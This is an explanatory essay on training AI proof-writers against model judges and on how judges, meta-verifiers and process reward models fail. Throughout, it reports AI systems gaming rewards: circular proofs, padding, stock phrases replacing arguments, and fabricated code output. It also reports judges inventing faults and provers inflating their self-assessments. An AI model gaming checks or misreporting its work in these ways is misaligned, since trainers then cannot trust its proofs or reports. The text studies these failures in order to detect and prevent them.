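A judge can refute a false line regardless of what the rest of the proof contains. For example, the claim that 3 always divides n or n + 1 fails at n = 1. But when a proof omits an argument, every statement in it may still be true, as in "n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), so 6 divides the product". The judge then has to notice the gap and decide whether the reader could fairly be expected to fill it.

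Mathematical skill can even make a model a worse judge, because a capable model fills gaps in a proof instead of flagging them. Naik and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B sometimes invented a justification that a proof lacked and then passed the proof. In other cases, it repeated the proof's flawed reasoning and approved it. They saw both failures in every model they examined.

Pandit and colleagues describe two similar cases from a fairly strong open judge, Seed-OSS-36B. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it only at a single point, and the judge accepted the step without mentioning the generalisation. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 began a proof by cases and left a case out. Every sentence about the remaining case could be correct, so a judge that checks only what is written would find no error.

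Omissions also make it harder to say where a proof fails. Kong and colleagues had their experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as slips of notation, because the first error in a model's proof is often trivial and the fatal one comes later. A judge trained only to find the first error could stop at a slip of notation and miss the fatal error.

### Rewarding a judge for real faults

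DeepSeekMath-V2, the prover that scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, learned from a judge that DeepSeek had trained for the purpose. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete, rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or critical gap. The clean n³ − n proof would get 1, and the false-step and circular proofs would get 0. The proof with the leap could get 0.5 or 0, depending on how serious the mathematician considers the omission.

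The judge reads the problem and the proof, without a reference solution, lists the faults it finds and then gives a score. In training it first earned

judge's reward = format × (1 − |judge's score − expert's score|)

where format is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 if it doesn't.

This reward can reinforce invented faults because it depends only on the judge's score, not on its reasons. Suppose the expert gave the false-step proof a 0. A judge that gives it 0 and points to n = 1 earns the full reward of 1. So does a judge that gives it 0 because "the factoring in step 1 is wrong", even though the factoring is fine.

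DeepSeek closed the loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which judges the judge. Mathematicians scored the judge's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned from those scores to check whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verdict. The reward became

judge's reward = format × (1 − |judge's score − expert's score|) × meta-verifier's score

Because the terms are multiplied together, the judge now gets a reward of 0 if it gives a correct score but invents its reasons. On held-out proofs, Shao and colleagues found that the average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same.

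The judge analyzes the key steps of a proof, but the prover receives only the final score. This score is a process reward in that it depends on the reasoning. Because it covers the whole proof, a rejection also penalizes the proof's sound steps, as an outcome reward would. However, the prover can't collect extra step scores by padding the proof.

### Paying the prover to admit mistakes

DeepSeek also wanted the prover to check its own work. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the judge easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

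prover's reward = format × (0.76 × judge's score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

self-assessment score = (1 − |prover's own score − judge's score|) × meta-verifier's score

The table shows this calculation for several attempts at the n³ − n theorem. The format score is 1 throughout, and the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks except where noted.

| Attempt | Judge's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
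|---|---|---|---|
| Clean proof | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Small gap, admitted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Small gap, denied | 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| False step, admitted | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| False step, denied | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circular proof that the judge accepts, fault admitted | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Circular proof that the judge accepts, fault denied | 1 | 1 | 1.00 if the meta-verifier misses it too |

The prover receives a reward of 0.24 if it admits a false step and nothing if it denies it. Fixing the step raises the reward to 1, so the prover has no reason to write bad proofs and report the errors. Shao and colleagues wanted the prover to look for its own mistakes and fix them before finishing.

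The last two rows are less reassuring because the formula compares the prover's assessment with the judge's. A prover that reports a fault the judge has missed loses up to 0.24, so the formula rewards honesty only when the judge is right.

The formula also discourages expressing doubt. Suppose the prover thinks its proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and will otherwise score 0. If the meta-verifier approves its analysis either way, claiming a score of 1 earns 0.144 on average for the self-assessment, while claiming 0.5 earns 0.12. A prover that thinks its proof is slightly more likely to score 1 than 0 therefore does best by claiming 1.

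### Training judges with fewer human labels

As a prover improves, its mistakes become subtler, and the judge needs new labelled examples of them. In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek produced these labels without people. The judge wrote several analyses of each new proof. The meta-verifier checked each analysis that reported a fault several times, and the analysis counted only if most of the checks confirmed it. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses had given it, or a 1 if no analysis found a real fault. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with the experts' judgments.

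In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also built a training set from model verdicts, but kept people in the process. To produce proofs for olympiad and Putnam problems, a model might write its own, rephrase a reference proof, or fill in key steps that the team had hidden. The last method tends to produce small omissions and unjustified transitions, which are the hardest to catch.

Three models then gave five verdicts on each proof, and the team kept only proofs with a unanimous verdict. People checked samples from each batch of proofs, which shared one problem source, one method and one model, and the team dropped the batch if they disagreed with the models too often. Of 30 batches, 18 passed, with average agreement of 94.3%. The final set has 20,904 examples, including reference proofs and deliberately empty ones. The checking took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated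 1,200 for labelling everything by hand.

Yang and colleagues rewarded their judge only for the right verdict. Since a verdict is either yes or no, even a random judge earns the reward half the time, and some rewarded responses contained loops, repeated phrases or abrupt conclusions. Once these appeared, training often collapsed within 5 to 10 updates. The team added another model that withholds the reward from garbled responses, and it flagged 0.6% to 2.0% of outputs in the period they sampled. This model does not check the mathematics, so a fluent response that reaches the right verdict by inventing a fault still earns full reward.

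On 238 human-labelled proofs, the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.8%, and the 32-billion-parameter judge's rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. The team also sorted the 97 flawed proofs by type and measured how often the smaller judge rejected them.

| Flaw | Share of flawed proofs (%) | Rejected before training (%) | Rejected after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete logic | 56.7 | 42.7 | 56.8 |
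| Invented conclusions | 27.8 | 41.3 | 55.6 |
| Unjustified assumptions | 15.5 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

Incomplete logic was by far the most common flaw. The judge missed it about as often as it missed invented conclusions, so in this test omissions were no harder to catch than false claims. Overall, the trained judge accepted about 43% of the flawed proofs and about 90% of the valid ones, so its respectable accuracy comes mainly from the valid proofs.

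### Shared blind spots

All these methods use models to check models, so the models may all miss the same faults. DeepSeek's set-up is especially open to this objection. The prover started each round of training as a copy of the judge, and from the second round on, the judge started from a model trained on both proving and judging. The meta-verifier also produced the scores behind the rise from 0.85 to 0.96, and the judge was trained to get high scores from it. The figure could have risen partly because the judge learned what the meta-verifier scores highly.

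Repeated analyses help only with flaws that the judge sometimes notices. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 analyses will find it 99.9% of the time, but the extra analyses add nothing if the judge never questions that kind of step.

The way the trainer combines the verdicts also matters. Suppose a judge catches a subtle flaw 30% of the time. A majority of eight independent checks would reject the proof only about 6% of the time, while a rule that requires all eight to approve would reject it 94% of the time. This may partly explain why majority votes helped Pandit and colleagues so little. Kong and colleagues use the unanimous rule in their own judge, which scored 82.1 on held-out proofs when only verdicts counted. However, the unanimous rule also rejects more valid proofs. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of them, eight independent checks together reject a third.

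Using judges from different companies may help less than hoped. Naik and colleagues tuned their final prompts on GPT-OSS-120B alone, but the prompts improved all four open models. They conclude that the models share many weaknesses. Shared weaknesses also affect the unanimous labels in *ProofVerifier*, because a flawed proof is labeled valid if all three models miss the flaw.

The evidence on models judging their own work is mixed. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. But Gemini's errors were also the hardest for GPT-5 to catch, so they may simply be subtle. All three models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly, which Pandit and colleagues take as a hopeful sign. This is a low bar, because a judge that approves every step gets the same share right as the prover.

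The best evidence against the objection comes from human experts. DeepSeek's final system kept a pool of proofs for each problem, analysed each proof 64 times and used the analyses to write better versions. Mathematicians then marked the best proof for each of 24 competition problems. They gave full marks to 20, including proofs for five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and all 20 had passed all 64 checks. On the others, the prover had usually identified the real faults in its own work. If the judge and the prover had tended to miss the same serious errors on such problems, the experts should have found more flawed proofs with perfect scores. But this was a small set of competition problems, and the experts saw only the system's top proof for each.

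### Rubrics and miracle steps

A judge may do better if it is given criteria for the particular problem. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026) give the judge a rubric of such criteria and have it score the whole solution against them. They designed this method to stop models from reaching right answers through bad reasoning.

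In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model had to find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies an equation for all positive integers n. It tried two pairs, which failed. Then it wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it, checked the case n = 1 and declared the problem solved. They call such a jump a miracle step.

Four annotators looked for unsound reasoning in the correct answers of a 4-billion-parameter model trained on outcome rewards. The 2025 version of the paper lists six kinds of unsound reasoning.

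| Kind | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3 and concluding "for all n" | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the right value after a confused derivation | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
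| Harmless error | Getting x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Miracle steps probably come partly from memory. When the researchers made the model answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound reasoning. A model that already has the answer can abandon a failing derivation and state the answer anyway, and an outcome reward reinforces this.

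In a proof task, the jump needs no memory at all, because the problem states the conclusion.

Training with rubric rewards cut miracle steps by 71%. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. These problems have final answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well a rubric would work on proofs. A prover can also learn to game the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained on rubrics in medicine and science gained credit for criteria that a panel of stronger judges said they had not met. Using a better judge during training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

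### What developers disclose

The leading companies have published little about how they reward written proofs. Pandit and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the training approaches of closed frontier models "remain a secret". DeepSeek's report is one exception. Another is *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes in detail the M3 model from the Chinese company MiniMax. MiniMax's blog post of the same title adds figures from an earlier training run.

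In that earlier run, a single judge scored each proof against a rubric. MiniMax compared its scores with those of an independent judge. The share of proofs that scored at least 0.7 from the training judge but at most 0.3 from the independent one rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. The average proof grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, which gave it more chances to contain the rubric's keywords. The share of proofs opening with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%. The prover also learned to write "it can be shown" or "after simplification" at the difficult points, and the judge rarely flagged these phrases because the text around them was correct.

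MiniMax built a four-stage judge for M3. A program first gives 0 to empty, repetitive or overlong proofs. A model then rewrites the remaining proofs in a standard format, so that a familiar heading or opening does not raise the score. Three judges score the rewritten proof, two using a rubric and one looking for errors without it. The prover receives the lowest of the three scores.

Taking the lowest score means that a bad proof must get past all three judges. If each independently accepted 20% of flawed proofs, only 0.8% would get through, but if all three missed the same flaws, the figure would stay at 20%. This rule again rejects more valid proofs: three independent judges that each reject 10% of them would together reject 27%. MiniMax accepts this tradeoff deliberately, reasoning that a wrong rejection usually loses one candidate, while training amplifies a wrongly accepted proof.

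Like DeepSeek, MiniMax gives one score per proof. Chen and colleagues say this avoids "inventing noisy step-level labels". They also skip any group of attempts whose scores are nearly equal, because dividing by the small standard deviation would magnify differences that are mostly noise.

MiniMax does not use M3 as its own judge in this stage, because its models were not yet reliable enough at checking proofs. It uses outside models, which the blog post describes only as "the latest frontier models". It later trained a version of M3 to find errors, with a reward of

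0.7 × match with the known errors + 0.3 × match with the known verdict

A judge that guesses the right verdict but invents the faults can still earn 0.3 under this scheme, whereas DeepSeek's reward would be 0 because it multiplies the scores. The errors and verdicts treated as known also come from the three-judge system, so the new judge learns to miss any kind of error that all three judges miss.

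With a search over many candidate proofs, M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, both above the gold-medal threshold. These totals don't show how much the training judge and the search each contributed. M3 also judges its own candidates during the search, and is instructed to separate what a proof contains from what it has inferred itself, so that it doesn't complete an unfinished argument. MiniMax reports that this instruction brought some of the largest gains.

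## Training a prover against an imperfect judge

Training makes a prover write more of whatever the model judge accepts, including incorrect proofs. A judge that is 97% accurate on the prover's first attempts can therefore be wrong about most of the later ones, even if the judge hasn't changed.

### How a 1% error takes over

Suppose that on a hard theorem, 10% of a prover's attempts are valid, 1% are circular, and 89% have other flaws. The judge accepts every circular proof and 80% of the valid ones and rejects everything else, so it is wrong about only 3% of attempts.

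In a crude model of reinforcement learning, each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of attempt by 1 plus the judge's acceptance rate for that kind, then rescales the frequencies to total 100%. Before rescaling, the frequency of circular proofs is multiplied by 2, that of valid proofs by 1.8, and that of all other attempts by 1.

| Rounds | Valid proofs (%) | Circular proofs (%) | Average reward | Judge's accuracy (%) |
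|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 97 |
| 5 | 61 | 10 | 0.59 | 77 |
| 10 | 76 | 22 | 0.83 | 63 |
| 20 | 55 | 45 | 0.89 | 44 |
| 40 | 13 | 87 | 0.97 | 10 |

The share of valid proofs rises to about 77% in round 9, then falls as circular proofs replace them. The reward keeps rising throughout, so a trainer who watched only the reward would miss the decline. Training on an imperfect reward past the point where true quality peaks is called overoptimisation.

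The circular proofs come to dominate because the judge accepts them slightly more often than valid ones. If it also accepted every valid proof, both kinds would double each round and circular proofs would level off at about 9%. In practice, circular proofs might still spread, because the same circular argument works for any theorem, while a valid proof has to fit the particular theorem.

The danger is greater on hard problems, because GRPO gives a passing attempt a larger advantage when fewer attempts pass. If only one of eight attempts passes, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +0.38 for each passing attempt when seven pass. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model against several judges on easy and hard problems, and the model learned to cheat only on the hard ones (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*). An accepted cheat on a hard problem carried about 2.6 times the advantage of one on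 an easy problem.

Speed also gives trainers a practical reason to use weaker judges. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small proof-writing model whose developers weighed agreement with human grades against speed and chose GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, as the judge.

### Random and systematic errors

The 1% error grew because the prover could reproduce it. A systematic error depends on something in the proof, such as a circular step or a stock phrase, and the prover may learn to write more of it. The prover can't learn to cause random errors, as when a judge misreports one verdict in a hundred by chance, because how likely they are depends only on whether the proof is valid.

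Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty judges and automatic checkers. For random errors they use a simple rule. Let FPR be the share of invalid proofs that the judge accepts and FNR the share of valid proofs that it rejects. A valid proof earns 1 − FNR on average and an invalid one earns FPR, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

If J is positive, the prover learns, but more slowly than with a perfect judge. If J is 0, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. In one cited study, rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards.

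Training tolerates random error only up to a point, though. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although J was 0.4. In another study, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual attempts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 percentage points. False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J.

In Kong and colleagues' test of university mathematics, GPT-5.5's J was 0.52. Model judges tend to miss particular kinds of flaw, such as skipped arguments, and a prover can learn to skip arguments. A J of 0.52 is therefore less reassuring than it would be if the judge's errors were random.

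Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately added errors to an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One faulty checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python". By Gupta and Joshi's figures, training with a correct checker gave 85.6% accuracy. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and fell to 0.6% with the "python" error.

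The model trained on "Certainly" put the word at the start and mostly still did the arithmetic correctly, while the model trained on "python" wrote code and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by averaging the advantages that a correct checker would have given to responses containing a trigger. Common triggers with a negative average led to collapse, while those with a positive average usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average died out because the correct part of the reward discouraged them.

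The phrases that MiniMax's prover learned seem to include both kinds. A valid argument can still follow an opening like "We are given", as the arithmetic could follow "Certainly", but writing "it can be shown" at the difficult point replaces the argument.

A judge that makes fewer errors can be worse to train on. One faulty checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. Another accepted them on one side only, so it made fewer errors at the start, but training on it gave worse results. A one-sided error seems to push the model steadily towards guessing too high or too low.

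False negatives were easier to overcome. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo, the other model, added repetitive English words that caused errors in the language-detection software. Both models still learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

### Training on process reward models alone

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) looked for systematic errors in two families of open PRMs. It used the last score from the Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of success after each step, and the lowest score from the Qwen PRM, which looks for the first wrong step.

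GPT-4o first edited existing solutions. Some edits changed only the style or order, so they should not affect the score. Others broke the logic or the match with the question, so they should lower the score sharply. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
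| Make it shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the wording within steps | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Stylistic changes barely affected either PRM's scores, while logical faults affected both unevenly. A solution to a different problem lost less than one with mismatched numbers, and invented assumptions hardly changed Skywork's scores. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers", but the Qwen PRM reacted strongly to two of the logical faults, so the conclusion is too strong for that model. The averages also don't fit their remark that Skywork reliably penalises swapped questions while Qwen largely misses them.

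Next they searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. Adding these tokens to eight other solutions raised the small Skywork PRM's average from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork PRM rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the Qwen PRM's average fell. On this test, the Qwen PRM looked the safest of the three.

The Qwen PRM did worst in training. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2024 AIME problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The trained model answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error, so it gets a perfect score under the minimum rule.

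The model trained against the small Skywork PRM wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. To see how much of the gain came from style, the team had the model's solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
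| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. The remaining 57% does not necessarily reflect better mathematics, since accuracy hardly changed. Rephrasing had lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only about 0.02, though that test used the larger Skywork PRM. So a PRM can score ordinary solutions about the same after rephrasing and still reward a style that the model learns in training.

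Reward hacking was easy in these runs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve almost no AIME problems (3–4% is about one in 30), so it had few correct solutions to learn from. The team reports no comparison run trained on correct answers. The problems had numerical answers instead of proofs, the PRMs were open models, and the reward didn't include a check of the answer. The runs don't show that a strong prover trained with a reliable final verdict would collapse similarly.

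In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in more PRMs, without training any models. They edited 4,687 solutions in ways that should not affect correctness: adding steps that restate or recheck earlier ones, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and adding words such as "clearly". The table shows how often each change raised a solution's score by more than 10%.

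| PRM | Added steps (%) | New order (%) | Confident words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6 | 21.5 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8 | 15.1 | 8.1 |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4 | 32.8 | 6.5 |
| Skywork | 11.8 | 30.2 | 9.5 |
| RLHFlow | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

RLHFlow's apparent robustness to padding is of little use if it also misses mistakes, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness to begin with, compared with 0.43 for Qwen. The reordering figures are less certain than the rest, because human checkers found that 11.3% of a sample of reordered solutions no longer made sense. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid solutions they found, but people checked only 500 altered solutions.

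### Measuring the damage exactly

Nobody can compute the true quality of a written proof, so it is hard to measure the damage done by a faulty judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task where a program can compute true quality. In this task, access rules allow or block an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the requested tool and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter model states the decision and explains which features caused it.

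There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can try them all and find the smallest sets that settle each decision. The true reward is high when an explanation cites such a set and little else. Citing irrelevant features is equivalent to padding a proof.

Suppose the rules block a request because it combines two features, private data and an outside domain. A lenient judge checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. The 0.7 in the table is invented.

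| Features cited | True reward | Lenient judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| The two that matter | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| One of the two | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| All ten | 0.33 | 1.0 |

Selection error is the chance that a judge prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. The lenient judge correctly ranks the first explanation above the second. It ties the first with the third, which is half an error, and ranks the third above the second, which is a full error. Over the three pairs, its selection error is 1.5/3 = 0.5, the same as choosing at random.

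The team measured the selection error of several faulty judges and then trained the model against each for 150 steps. The true reward was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs.

| Judge | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
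| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features when trained against the two judges that never penalised them. In the first run with the lenient judge, the judge's score reached 0.940 on new cases while the true reward fell to 0.667. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three determined the outcome.

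The model learned almost nothing from the judge that checked only the decision, because nearly every attempt stated the right decision. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight attempts earned the same reward and so gave no training signal. A judge that checked only the last line of a proof would have the same problem.

Misreading each feature 15% of the time is a random error but a large one, because with ten features per explanation, about 80% of explanations contain at least one misreading. When the misreading rate was 5% per feature, the true reward still reached 0.821.

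Training against a judge with incomplete rules did no harm. At the end of training, the judge scored the model's explanations more than 0.3 too low, but it usually ranked them correctly, and marking every attempt down equally doesn't change GRPO's advantages.

The language model also did no harm, but it only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and a program calculated the score. Judging a proof is much harder, and this result comes from a single run.

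Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with exact judging, as

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that had a training signal

In their first set of runs, β was 1.81 for judges that scored too generously and 0.77 for those that scored too harshly. Generous judges were again more harmful when the team repeated the work with different software and models, but the generous judge reduced reward by between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the first set. The team could not explain the difference. The formula can therefore help identify which judges are worse, but it can't predict how much reward a run will lose.

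### Why the judge's own records can't reveal its mistakes

When a judge accepts a subtle proof, the proof may be valid, or it may have a gap that the judge missed. The judge gives the same score in both cases, so the prover receives the same update. If the trainer has only the judge's verdicts, nothing recorded during training can distinguish the two cases.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this argument. Without other information about correctness, no monitor can detect that accepted errors exist or reliably identify which responses contain them, and no method is guaranteed to reduce them without also reducing correct responses. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge therefore can't reveal the errors. A mathematician or a better model might still find them by reading the saved proofs, because that provides other information about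 correctness.

They also work out when the share of wrong responses among accepted ones will grow. Let g, h and r be the average directions in which the model's parameters must move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses more probable, and let q be the current share of wrong responses among those accepted. The share grows when

(h − g) · (g − r) + q × |h − g|² > 0

The first term is positive if learning to write correct responses instead of rejected ones also moves the model towards the cheat, and negative if it moves the model away. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so cheating can reinforce itself. In a simulation that started with q at 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, as in the circular-proof example, and at 50% it fell from the start.

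The theory assumes that the judge never rejects a correct response and that training follows the exact average update. Neither assumption holds for a real prover. But the argument about the two possibilities doesn't depend on the details of training, and it implies that every defence needs information the judge lacks.

### Auditing a judge before training

One source of such information is a test of the judge on flaws that the trainer already knows about. Lyu and colleagues combine that test with a sample of the prover's own work. For each flaw they calculate

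exposure = attempts per training step × share of attempts with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 attempts per step, the circular proofs in the first example start with an exposure of 256 × 0.01 × 1 = 2.56.

The team tested the idea on 14 crude cheats, such as answering with a lone "{" or with just "Thought process:". The model wrote these on its own only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the team first trained it to produce them at various rates. They then ran GRPO against seven judges on problems with whole-number answers. Cheating took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the cheat with the highest exposure spread first. The cheat the judge accepted most often spread first in only 6. No cheat with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs.

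A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would learn to cheat it. The model learned to cheat a 97.9% accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems, but cheated a 93.3% accurate judge in only one of three. The overall error rate also predicted little in Egashira's arithmetic experiments. Whether the model learns to cheat depends on how often it writes the particular flaws that the judge accepts.

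Such an audit would be harder for proofs, because recognising a missing case takes a mathematician, while a program can detect a lone "{". Rare flaws also require large samples, because a flaw in one attempt out of a thousand would appear about four times in 4,000. Exposure predicts only the first cheat, and in several runs that cheat was later replaced by one that the judge accepted more often.

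Some checks on the judge take little effort. A trainer can measure selection error on pairs of good and deliberately spoiled proofs, and *EST-PRM*'s edits need no training runs. A trainer can also test the judge on false theorems. For example, the circular proof that 6 divides n³ − n can be reused for the false claim that 7 divides it, and a judge that accepts the proof for 7 has a serious problem.

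### Retraining the judge and slowing the prover

Fixing the flaws an audit finds may delay cheating only briefly. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first cheat in two of their runs and trained again, the model found another one each time, only 10 training steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

Retraining the judge can help more than blocking a single pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers searched for short texts that fooled judges, then retrained the judges on those texts. The average number of false positives during GRPO fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses that occurred with the original judges happened again with the retrained ones. But a new search found texts that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. This suggests that a trainer has to keep retraining the judge while the prover improves, as DeepSeek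 did between rounds.

A trainer can also limit how far the prover drifts from the original model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a run in which a small model graded answers to grade-school problems from 1 to 5. The grades rose sharply while accuracy on new problems peaked early, and the trained model fooled the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. A penalty on drift prevented the worst of this. Gradient regularisation, which steers training away from regions where small changes in the model have large effects on the reward, did too, and it led to better final accuracy. But Moya and colleagues show that these penalties can't guarantee fewer false positives without losing correct responses, because they contain no information about which answers are right.

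### Keeping a second judge out of training

A second judge can supply the missing information if it fails on different proofs. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with puzzles in which a model must find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker tests only whether the rule gives the right direction for the listed trains, so a model can pass by stating each train's direction separately, as in "train 0 goes east".

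The second checker renames each train and applies the same rule again, so a real rule still works but a list of names fails. When a model trained on the first checker and the second was used only for measurement, a gap between the two scores opened midway through training and kept growing. When an identical model trained on the second checker, the gap stayed near zero. The checkers are ordinary programs, so exact checking doesn't prevent gaming if a program checks the wrong thing, as with a faulty formal statement in Lean.

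This second checker works because its designers knew which shortcut to exclude. For written proofs, the second judge is usually another language model, which may share the first one's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. In another study they review, a writing model trained against one judge also learned to fool a stronger judge that the researchers had reserved for evaluation.

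In its simplest version of the idea, *EST-PRM* took the lower of two scores, one from a PRM and one from a small language model. This separated altered solutions from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was the most balanced of the three simple defences that Shihab and colleagues tried, but it still missed many altered solutions.

A held-out judge is still useful for detecting when a prover is gaming the training judge. MiniMax noticed its prover's tricks because an independent judge disagreed with the training judge more and more often. That disagreement was stronger evidence of gaming than agreement would have been of valid proofs.

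### Human spot checks

People can find flaws that every model judge misses, but they are slow. Egashira and colleagues tested how often training needs a correct verdict by replacing their faulty checker with an exact one at regular intervals. An exact check every tenth step was enough to get past the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse took one every second step. Even then, the model usually kept its trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

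Moya and colleagues checked individual responses instead. They trained a very small model to replace digits according to given rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and earlier ones wrong. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

Then they audited some of the accepted responses and added a correction to each update. The correction makes the errors they found less probable, but leaves out any change that would affect how fast total acceptance grows. When they audited every accepted response, 97.2% were correct, and when they audited a quarter, 95.2% were. Auditing a quarter was nearly enough because one kind of cheat accounted for the problem here, whereas proofs can go wrong in many more ways.

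Auditing a quarter of accepted proofs would also take a great deal of expert time. A run of 300 steps with 256 attempts each produces 76,800 proofs. If the judge accepts half of them, the audit would cover 9,600. The mathematicians who marked Pandit and colleagues' olympiad solutions took about two and a half hours for each, and at that pace the audit would take 24,000 hours.

Noticing a problem takes far less work than correcting it. If 10% of accepted proofs are bad, checking 30 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one, but the chance drops to 26% if only 1% are bad. Checking only proofs that the judge accepted also helps. In the example at the start, circular proofs make up 1% of all attempts but one in nine of the accepted ones, so checking 30 accepted proofs before training began would give a 97% chance of finding one.

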